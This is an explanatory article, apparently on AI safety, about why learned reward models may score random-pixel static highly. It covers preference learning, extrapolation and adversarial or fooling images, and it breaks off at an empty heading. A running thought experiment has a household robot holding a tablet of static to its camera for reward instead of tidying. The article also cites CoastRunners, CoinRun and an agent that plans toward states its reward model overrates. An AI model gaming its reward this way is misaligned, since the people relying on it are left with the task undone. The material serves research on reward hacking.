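# Reward models that score unfamiliar inputs highly: random-pixel observations and goal misgeneralization

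## Reward models and the random-pixel example

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would approve of what an artificial agent does or sees. Engineers use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains agents using numerical scores. At best, the predictions are accurate only on inputs that resemble the training data. The network also scores other inputs, such as a screen of random pixels, and those scores may be high even though nobody intended them to be.

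*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard reinforcement learning setup. At each timestep, an agent takes an action, such as a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The agent's policy gives a probability for each possible next action, based on the history of actions and observations so far. A reward function assigns a number to each state, observation or action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of these numbers over time.

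A video game comes with a score that can serve as its reward function, but for a household task somebody has to supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, so a designer would need to describe, in terms of pixel brightness, what a clean table looks like from every angle and in any light. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written robot rewards as complex and brittle, the product of long trial and error. Rewarding something easier to compute risks reward misspecification, where the reward given in training does not match what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along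 the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could get a high score without finishing the race.

Most people can recognize a clean table without being able to define one. Having a person score every frame of the robot's behavior would be impractical because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So designers collect human judgments on a small sample, train a network to predict the judgments, and let the network score everything else. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 900 judgments, which took under an hour, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. The network's scores only approximate the true reward, meaning the score the designers would want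 given.

### Training on comparisons

The judgments are often comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters two clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better; raters could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". People gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of robot reward models, and add that a ranking has to be converted into a number before an agent can train on it.

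The standard conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The network gives a score to every frame, and the score r of a clip is the sum over its frames. The probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess players' Elo ratings use the same principle. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. If A leads by 2 and the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.13 and the weights change very little. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes A's score down and B's up. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes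 make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so scores of 2 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 100. If the two clips are equally long, adding a constant to every frame's score doesn't change this difference, so comparisons can't determine the scale's zero point. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the network's outputs to an average of zero.

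The arbitrary zero point is often harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the result that, in the ideal case where raters see everything and their choices follow the formula, the comparisons determine each sequence's total reward up to one shared constant, which does not affect which policy is best. A constant does matter when the agent's actions can end an episode early. If every step gives a small positive reward, the agent gets more reward by prolonging the task. If subtracting a constant makes every step's reward slightly negative, the agent does better by finishing at once. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the general result that, in such tasks, two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different best policies even though they predict identical comparisons. A score of zero from a reward model therefore does not mean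 that an input is neutral or unknown.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much an unlimited number of comparisons could determine about the reward, for several kinds of data. If raters compare whole trajectories, each covering everything that happens from the start of an episode onwards, their choices don't constrain the reward at all on steps the agent could never reach. They also leave some freedom to move reward between earlier and later steps. If raters can compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, their choices determine the reward of every physically possible step. Comparisons with the empty fragment fix the zero point of the reward.

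These theorems imply that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would score static correctly, because a robot in front of a flickering television is in a physically possible situation. But they assume that raters have judged every possible pair many times, and no real data set comes close.

### How little of the input space the training data cover

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues built for Atari games takes 84 by 84 pixel images as input. A greyscale frame of that size has 7,056 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are 256^7056 possible frames, or about 10^16,992.

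Nearly all possible frames look like television static. In a picture of a room, neighboring pixels mostly have similar brightness, because walls and tabletops are fairly even. A crude test for a picture is therefore whether each pixel is within 16 levels of the pixel to its left. Fewer than one frame in 10^6,200 passes. Real pictures have edges, where brightness jumps, but even if a tenth of the pixels are allowed to break the rule, the fraction that passes is still below one in 10^4,500. In this sense, a random-pixel observation, in which each pixel takes its value independently at random, is the typical frame, and a view of a living room is extremely rare.

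Training uses very few of the possible frames. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons between clips of 25 timesteps, or at most 275,000 timesteps of video. Current robot reward models use far more. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, drawing eight frames at a time from each. Even a billion distinct frames would be only one in every 10^16,983 possible frames.

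The count alone does not show that static is out-of-distribution. An out-of-distribution input must be unlike the training data, not just absent from it. A new photograph of the same living room is also absent from the training set, but a decent network will score it sensibly because it resembles photographs that are there. Static is unlike the training data on any reasonable measure of similarity. Leike and colleagues state that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on.

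The count does show where the human judgments end. The training loss has a term for each pair of clips that someone compared, but none for static, so the score for static is a by-product of weights fitted to those comparisons. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports the consequence in a small simulated world, where the reward outside the training distribution was "largely unconstrained by the data" and in places spuriously high.

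### A household robot and a screen full of static

The running example below is a thought experiment with invented numbers. A household robot has a camera and the job of keeping a living room tidy. Its designers trained a reward model on people's ratings of many frames from the camera. The model works well on ordinary views of the room, scoring a messy room at −2 and a clean room at 3, but it scores static at 9. Raters never saw a frame of static, so no rating corrected that score. The room contains a tablet, which the robot can set to display static and hold up to the camera.

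Suppose the reward model scores one frame per second for an hour. If the robot tidies, the score rises evenly from −2 to 3 over the first half hour and stays at 3 for the second, for a total of 6,300. If the robot instead spends two minutes fetching the tablet and holds it in front of the lens for the remaining 58, the total is 31,080. Holding up the tablet therefore earns about five times as much reward as tidying, even though it leaves the room a mess.

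The screen matters because an agent cannot feed pixels directly to its reward model. Leike and colleagues note that if an input fools a reward model, the agent would still have to find a way to bring it about in its environment. An input is reachable if the agent's own actions can bring it about. A robot in an empty white room, with no screen and nothing to build one from, might have no way to reach static, however highly the model scores it.

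*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an earlier, related example, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes and might simply close its eyes. The fault there is in a rule that somebody wrote, which a black frame satisfies because it contains no visible mess. The high score for random pixels comes instead from a learned reward model. The same paper briefly anticipates this case, warning that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may have pathologically high values somewhere.

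The closest published match to the tablet story is an Alignment Forum post, *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*. It argues that a random function that fits the training data will probably give some strange input a higher output than any real picture receives. The agent in the post is much more capable than the household robot. It reads the reward model's weights, computes which states would score extremely high, and plans a route to one of them. Such a state is a searched input, meaning one that an optimization process has picked for its score. The static on the tablet is random, so the household robot needs less skill than the agent in the post but more luck, because the static has to score high without having been selected for its score.

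The reward model is the least speculative part of the setup. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on 45,000 scored robot episodes and used one of their models to train a real robot. They also tested 22 vision-language models (networks that take in both images and text) as robot reward models, and none did well across all tasks. Liang and colleagues write that reward models in use are often given trajectories far from their training data, but they mean robots that fail in new ways while exploring, and a failure such as a dropped cup is much less unfamiliar than random pixels.

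The example's invented score of 9 for static, against 3 for a clean room, overstates the problem because the reward models in these two projects have a maximum score. *RoboReward* grades a whole episode from 1 to 5, and *Robometer* estimates progress in each frame from 0 to 1. Static could therefore at most tie with a perfectly finished task. Frame by frame, it could still score higher than all the unfinished work, which may be enough to make a robot prefer static to half an hour of tidying.

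### Goal misgeneralization

People sometimes classify the tablet story as goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe the textbook case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end. When the researchers then placed the coin randomly, the agent ran skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same points in training. If the agent had instead blundered into enemies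 or got stuck in the new levels, that would have been capability misgeneralization, which means incompetence in a new situation. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that correct feedback distinguishes these cases from those like the CoastRunners boat, where the reward itself was poorly chosen. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior.

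The household robot does not obviously fit that description. Its raters correctly judged every frame they saw, just as the game correctly scored every coin. But the network trained on their ratings gives static a 9, and a robot that holds up the tablet receives exactly the reward that network assigns. It is therefore unclear what to call the failure. Two more basic questions are why a network that never saw static in training would score it above a clean room, and whether a robot would ever get as far as holding up the tablet.

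## What a reward model returns on inputs it was never trained on

The training ratings don't cover random-pixel images, so the reward model's score for them depends on what the network learned to detect in ordinary frames, on its architecture, and partly on its random initial weights.

### Many networks fit the same ratings

Suppose the living room has a speckled carpet. The carpet shows when the room is clean, and toys cover it when the room is messy. Let s be the amount of speckle in a frame and c the amount of clutter. In the training frames both run from 0 to 1, and s always equals 1 − c. A network can then predict the ratings from speckle, from clutter or from a mixture:

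| Rule the network learned | Messy room (s = 0, c = 1) | Clean room (s = 1, c = 0) | Static (s = 2.2, c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5s − 2 | −2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 − 5c | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 + 2.5s − 2.5c | −2 | 3 | 6 |

The three rules give the same score to every training frame, so more ratings of the same kind could never distinguish them. Static has more speckle than any carpet and contains no toys, so the first rule gives it the score of 9 in the running example. But if the second network measured clutter by counting edges, it would give static a very low score, because static is full of edges.

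In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained models from several fields with different random seeds. The retrained versions of each model were equally accurate on ordinary test data but behaved differently on out-of-distribution data, a problem the paper calls underspecification.

Reward models that are about equally accurate on ordinary test data can disagree on unfamiliar texts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three language tasks and three network sizes, changing only the random seeds. Within each group of 25, accuracy on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate texts, they picked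 different ones more than half the time. This is weak evidence by itself, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. Stronger evidence is that the models' rankings agreed less and less as reinforcement learning moved the texts away from their starting point. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, so reward models built on the same pretrained network may also share mistakes.

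*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared preference data and a base network but whose scores still differed in ways a constant shift doesn't explain. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared how ten public reward models scored every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Even models from the same developer ranked the answers very differently.

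In a maze experiment, the random seed alone could change which rule an agent learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, again changing only the seed, then offered each a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so some agents had probably learned to find the line through the green color channel and others through the red one. In a further run of 512 agents, exactly one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. These agents were policies, not reward models, but out of several hundred reward models that all appear to work on ordinary frames, one could similarly give static a very unusual score.

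### Scores that keep rising outside the training range

Networks often continue the trends in their training data beyond the range of that data. Suppose raters saw clean rooms mostly in daylight, so that the reward rises from 0 to 1 as a frame's average brightness b goes from 0.2 to 0.6. The fitted line is r = 2.5(b − 0.2). A white frame has a brightness of 1.0, so the line gives it a reward of 2.0, twice the highest value in training.

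Reward models built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, can return arbitrarily high or low scores far from their training data. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score is a linear function of the pixels. Multiplying all the pixel values in a frame by a growing factor t traces a straight path through these regions. Each region is convex, so the path cannot re-enter one it has left, and because the number of regions is finite, it eventually stays in one. From there on, the score is a + mt for some constants a and m, so it rises or falls without limit unless m is exactly 0.

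Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this argument to prove a theorem about classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into confidences. The confidence in class k is e^(score of k) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all classes. Far from the data, every score changes linearly with distance, so in almost every direction the score with the greatest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the confidence in that class approaches 100%.

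The theorem doesn't specify how far out the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on simple mathematical functions and found that the line begins almost at the edge of the training data. Along directions from the origin, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The extrapolation can be correct if the true function is linear and the training data include examples in every direction. Photographs of a living room don't meet the second condition, because none of them lies near the direction of static.

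It is less clear how much of this applies to static. If each pixel is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average brightness of static is 0.5, and the brightness rule above gives it 0.75, less than a well-lit clean room. Static isn't far from the origin either, since it is about as far from an all-black frame as a plain grey frame with a brightness of 0.58. It is extreme in other respects, such as texture. Its neighboring pixels differ on average by a third of the full brightness range, much more than in most photographs. So a rising trend raises static's score only if the score rises with something like texture, as it does in the first carpet rule.

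A camera also limits how far a trend can continue, since no pixel can be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. To test whether high confidence persists under this limit, they multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then reduced any value brighter than white to white. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28.1 for one of house numbers. Each of the four classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images after this reduction. A tablet could display such images. With a factor of 8.1, the median for one set of photographs, about 88% of the pixel values reach the maximum, so the image is mostly white with darker specks. But these images are not purely random, because the researchers chose the factor for its effect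 on the classifier.

The network's design can also limit the score. Many networks contain layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A vector of n such numbers always has length √n, whatever the input, so a score that is a weighted sum of them has a fixed maximum. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded on all inputs. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs.

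They also tested ordinary networks on a practical problem, predicting a structural property of proteins larger than any in the training set. The networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for those without it. Transformers, the usual basis for current reward models, normally include layer normalization or a close relative of it, so unlimited growth mostly affects other designs. Even with a ceiling on its scores, though, the household robot's reward model could still score an unfamiliar input above a clean room, because the ceiling may be well above the clean room's score.

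### Scores that drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite tendency to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs or sketches. The outputs generally moved toward a constant, close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input.

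With squared error as the loss, that constant is the average label. If three fifths of the household robot's training frames showed a messy room rated −2 and two fifths showed a clean room rated 3, the average would be 0. A network that followed this pattern would score static near 0, well below the 3 for a clean room.

This happens because the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. For example, a unit might have weights (1, 0) and a bias of 0.5. A familiar input of (4, 1) gives an output of 4.5. An unfamiliar input of (0.2, 4) is about as large, but most of it is multiplied by zero, so the output is only 0.7. After many layers, the biases determine most of the result.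 Kang and colleagues measured this fading in image classifiers. They also found that when the signal entering the later layers is zero, the output closely matches the best constant.

They report two exceptions. One is images that an optimizer has altered to fool the network. The other is a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its estimates moved toward the constant as expected when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels to extreme values. The more noise they added, the older the network rated the faces. The researchers were not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. As in the speckled carpet example, a single numerical output rose as random noise replaced the picture, though the faces were still partly visible, so this was not quite a test of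 pure static.

For reward models that learn from comparisons, it is unclear what the constant should be. A network that gives every frame the same score predicts 50% for every pair of clips, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever that score is. Something else has to set the constant. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which makes 0 the best constant. It seems reasonable to expect such models to drift toward 0, but the 2023 experiments did not include networks trained on comparisons.

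The constant that a reward model returns on unfamiliar inputs can also be high. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from the pretrained language model Llama 2 to score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Some training questions were about facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. One model was trained on only correct answers to those questions, and another on only wrong answers. For both models, half the answers to familiar questions were correct. On new questions about unfamiliar facts, the first model's scores drifted toward 1 and the second's toward 0. The constant therefore depended on the labels of the unfamiliar training examples rather than the average label across all the training data.

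The same researchers trained a more typical reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, a separate language model. It greatly overestimated the quality of texts on unfamiliar subjects. These inputs looked like normal questions and answers, so they were much less strange than static, but the result suggests how static could score well without any runaway trend. If the robot's training data included some dark or blurry frames that were hard to judge, and most of them happened to come from clean rooms, the network might learn to give about 3 to any input it can't recognize.

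### Whether the two tendencies conflict

The two findings are compatible because they concern different distances from the training data. The 2018 theorem describes what happens as pixel values grow without limit, while the 2023 experiments used images with normal pixel values and many thousands of pixels. The same network's output can stay near a constant on most unfamiliar images and grow large only when pixel values are beyond what any camera could produce.

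Ziomek and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. With very many input dimensions, a wide ReLU network is nearly constant over a region that holds inputs of moderate size, and most of the inputs in that region can be unfamiliar. Their proof of unlimited growth also requires training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, and in high dimensions most pairs are close to perpendicular. Whether this is true of images depends on how engineers prepare the data. Raw pixel values are never negative, so even two independent frames of static have a cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Subtracting the average brightness first lowers the similarity to about 0.

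Static on a tablet has ordinary pixel values and many dimensions, so the better default guess is that the reward model's output will drift toward a constant. That guess is wrong when static contains a lot of a feature the network has learned to reward, as in the wrinkles example. Whether the network learns such a feature depends partly on chance during training, so nobody can tell from the theory alone how a particular reward model will respond.

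### How confident classifiers are about noise

Researchers have tested classifiers on noise much more often than reward models. In an early and widely known example, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it random noise. Its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91% for Gaussian noise, whose pixel values follow a bell curve, and 83% for uniform noise, which matches the static in the running example. With ten digits to choose from, a network whose output had drifted all the way to the constant would have had a confidence of about 10%.

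A confidence of 91% can come from a modest difference in scores. If the other nine digits share the remaining 9% equally, the leading digit's score is only about 4.5 points higher than each of theirs, because softmax exponentiates the scores.

The paper's main result, however, was that real digits usually got even higher confidence than noise. A randomly chosen digit got higher confidence than a Gaussian noise image 90% of the time and a uniform noise image 99% of the time, so low confidence is a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes a way to widen this gap. In one comparison, the method cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, while accepting 95% of the familiar ones.

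Hein and colleagues repeated the test with four classifiers. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from uniform noise, then blurred both kinds slightly.

| Training images | Average confidence on real images | Average confidence on noise | How often noise beats a real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 0.2% |
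| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 5.7% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 17.3% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 32.8% |

In every row, confidence is lower on noise than on real images, but far above the 10% or 1% that an even guess would give. So the outputs do drift toward a constant, but they stop well short of it. Confidence on noise for the digit classifier is about half what Hendrycks and Gimpel found, possibly because of the different network, the different noise or a stronger penalty on large weights. The last column matters most for the household robot. The classifier for 100 kinds of photograph was more confident about noise than about a real photograph in almost a third of cases, even though nobody had chosen the noise to fool it.

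This high confidence is avoidable. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalized confident predictions on them, confidence on noise fell to 10% for the ten-class networks and 1% for the hundred-class one. The error rate on real images rose by less than one percentage point. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

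The classifier results probably overstate how often a reward model would favor noise. A classifier's confidence is high if any one of its ten or hundred scores is well above the others, whereas a reward model typically has only one score, and that score has to be high. The results still show that networks can respond strongly to inputs with no recognizable content.

### Why an average score can be enough

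For a reward-maximizing agent to choose static, static only needs to score higher than the other available options. Suppose the reward model follows the drift and gives static a score of 0. In the ordinary living room, an hour of static, including two minutes to fetch the tablet, then earns −240, while tidying earns 6,300, so the robot tidies.

Now suppose a pipe has burst. The robot can usefully mop for an hour, but every view of the wet floor scores −3 until the job is done. Mopping earns −10,800 over the hour, and looking at static on the tablet earns −360. The reward model rates static as only average, but everything else the robot can bring about scores lower.

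Even without a flood, the tablet can earn a higher total score than tidying when static scores lower than a clean room, because tidying takes half an hour and scores are low during that time. A clean room scores 3, but in a one-hour run the tablet earns more if static scores above about 1.9. In a two-hour run the threshold is about 2.4, and it gets closer to 3 as the run gets longer.

In one of the 2023 experiments by Kang and colleagues, the same effect was useful. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible response to a ten-class image question. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Over the training data, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved toward the averages of −3.5 for each class and 0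 for declining, so the system sensibly declined more and more often. This worked because the designers had provided a safe option and given it the higher default, whereas for the robot in the flooded room, the option with the higher default is the tablet.

### Whether static has a true reward

Calling a high score for static a mistake, as the argument has so far, assumes that static has a correct score, which isn't obvious. The designers may never have thought about static, and a rater who saw a clip of it could reasonably answer "can't tell". Ziomek and colleagues make the general point that nobody can say what a good prediction is outside the training data without further assumptions.

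The task is difficult partly because a frame of static contains no information about the room. The room behind the tablet may be messy, which is worth −2, or clean, which is worth 3. Since the designers care about the room, the same frame can have different true rewards. A reward model that receives only the frame could at best return an average over the situations in which static appears.

The argument assumes only that a frame of static is no better than an ordinary frame of the same room. That is easy to accept, because holding a tablet in front of the camera doesn't pick up any toys. If the reward model still scores static higher, it ranks the two frames in the wrong order, and the robot acts on that order. This is true whether the designers would have scored static at −2 or −5.

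The judgment is limited to ordinary frames because the designers, too, would prefer the tablet if the robot's only alternative were to knock over a lit candle.

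## Random inputs and inputs found by search

The statement that the household robot's reward model gives static a score of 9 could mean that a typical frame of static scores about 9, or that at least one of the 10^16,992 possible frames looks like static and scores 9. The second claim is much weaker. The running example requires the first, because nobody chose the frame on the tablet for its score, but the best-known evidence about networks and meaningless images mostly supports the second.

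### A linear model with 7,056 pixels

A model simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the two claims can differ. Its inputs are greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its score is a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixel values. Each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, decided by a coin flip, and we assume that exactly half come out positive.

In a random frame, each pixel is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The positive and negative weights cancel on average, so the mean score is 0. The score's standard deviation is 0.01 × √(7,056/12), or about 0.24, which puts about 95% of random frames within 0.5 of zero.

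The highest-scoring frame is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. It scores 3,528 × 0.01, or about 35, which is roughly 145 standard deviations above the mean. Because coin flips chose the signs of the weights, this frame looks like any other random scatter of black and white pixels, but a scatter made with new coin flips would usually score within 1 of zero.

Random draws would almost certainly never find the highest-scoring frame. A tablet that showed 30 new random frames a second for a year would show almost a billion, and the highest score among them would be about 1.5. The chance that a single random frame scores at least a tenth of the maximum is less than one in 10^47.

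A search finds the highest-scoring frame almost immediately. The gradient of the score gives how much the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so the search can make pixels with positive weights white and pixels with negative weights black. A search that uses only the scores takes a little longer. It can try each pixel in white and then in black, keep whichever scores higher, and finish after one pass through the frame.

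The gap widens as frames get larger. With n pixels, the best frame scores √(3n) standard deviations above the mean, whatever the size of the weights. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so its best frame scores about 670 standard deviations above the mean.

Weights like these could go unnoticed in a working reward model if they were one component of a network whose other parts scored rooms sensibly. An ordinary photograph is unrelated to the coin flips, so this component would usually change the photograph's score by less than 1. Training on ratings of ordinary frames would therefore push only weakly toward removing the component.

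The linear model can't explain a high score for typical static. Its average score over random frames equals its score for a plain mid-grey frame, so it doesn't score typical static higher than a grey wall. To do that, a network needs a non-linear feature, such as the amount of speckle in the carpet example. Nearly all random frames contain about the same amount of speckle, so a network with this feature gives them about the same score, whichever one the tablet shows.

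### Small changes that add up

A search can also start from an ordinary picture, such as a photograph of the messy room, which scores −2. Shifting each pixel by 0.07 in whichever direction raises the linear score increases the score by about 5, the full difference between a messy room and a clean one. Each shift is about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, so the photograph looks a little grainy. Random shifts of the same size would typically change the score by only 0.06.

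An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to mislead a network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such inputs exist because networks behave much like linear models, in which thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. In one test, they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction. The pattern of shifts follows the signs of the trained weights, and a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. So the direction that most changes a model's output can look meaningless even when the weights are trained rather than random.

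Later work found problems with the linear explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of images for which the same search on a linear model produces a genuine image of the other class. Whether the best image looks like noise therefore depends on the pattern in the weights as well as the number of pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks are less linear in the searched direction than in a random one, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The 7,056-pixel model shows that typical and best scores can be very far apart, but it does not reliably predict how a deep network responds to inputs between the starting input and the one found by search.

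### Images that fool classifiers

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a search can easily find meaningless images that a classifier labels with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a collection of images and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradient. Starting from static, it took fewer than 50 generations to find images that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled with at least 99.99% confidence, for every digit from 0 to 9. These images, which the researchers called fooling images, still looked like static.

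A larger network was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, gave 99% confidence to static-like images for only 45 of the classes. The median confidence was 21.59%. An ordinary search may therefore fail to find a static-like image that a given network scores very highly, even if one exists.

The researchers had more success when they evolved formulas that set each pixel's color from its position. Such formulas tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition. The median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and some images contained hints of the class. The "baseball" image, for example, had red stitching on a white background.

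A third method follows the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it in 2013 to create images that maximize the score for a class, hoping to see what the network had learned. They penalized large pixel values during the search, and recognizable parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles appeared. Nguyen and colleagues repeated this work and reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding the penalty made the images more recognizable and the confidence slightly lower. How a high-scoring image looks therefore depends on the search as well as on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise attribute the geometric shapes in the evolved patterns to the search method.

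"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test that gives the clearest comparison of random and searched images. The researchers fed 1,000 images of Gaussian noise to a network trained on ten classes of photographs, and in 93.4% of cases the network gave more than 50% confidence to some class. This supports the claim about typical static less strongly than it seems to, because about half of those images were classified as frogs and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. A reward model gives a single score, so the fair comparison is with one class fixed in advance. If that class had been "truck", random noise would have failed every time. When the researchers moved each noise image one step along the gradient for "truck", the method succeeded every time. For airplanes, the hardest class, one step worked in 24.7% of cases.

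Training a network on the kind of input that fools it also works less reliably for inputs found by search than for random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise until it made no confident mistakes on such noise, but a single gradient step still produced noise that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to a digit classifier's training data as an extra class. They did this for 15 rounds, and each time evolutionary search found new images that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round of the same retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect it helped more there because evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

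Images found by search are partly specific to the network used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues took two AlexNet-style networks that differed only in their random initial weights, evolved patterned images against one, and showed them to the other. The two networks chose the same label for 64.4% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. The search evidently exploited some features that both networks learned and some quirks that only one of them had.

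### Networks whose best images are recognizable

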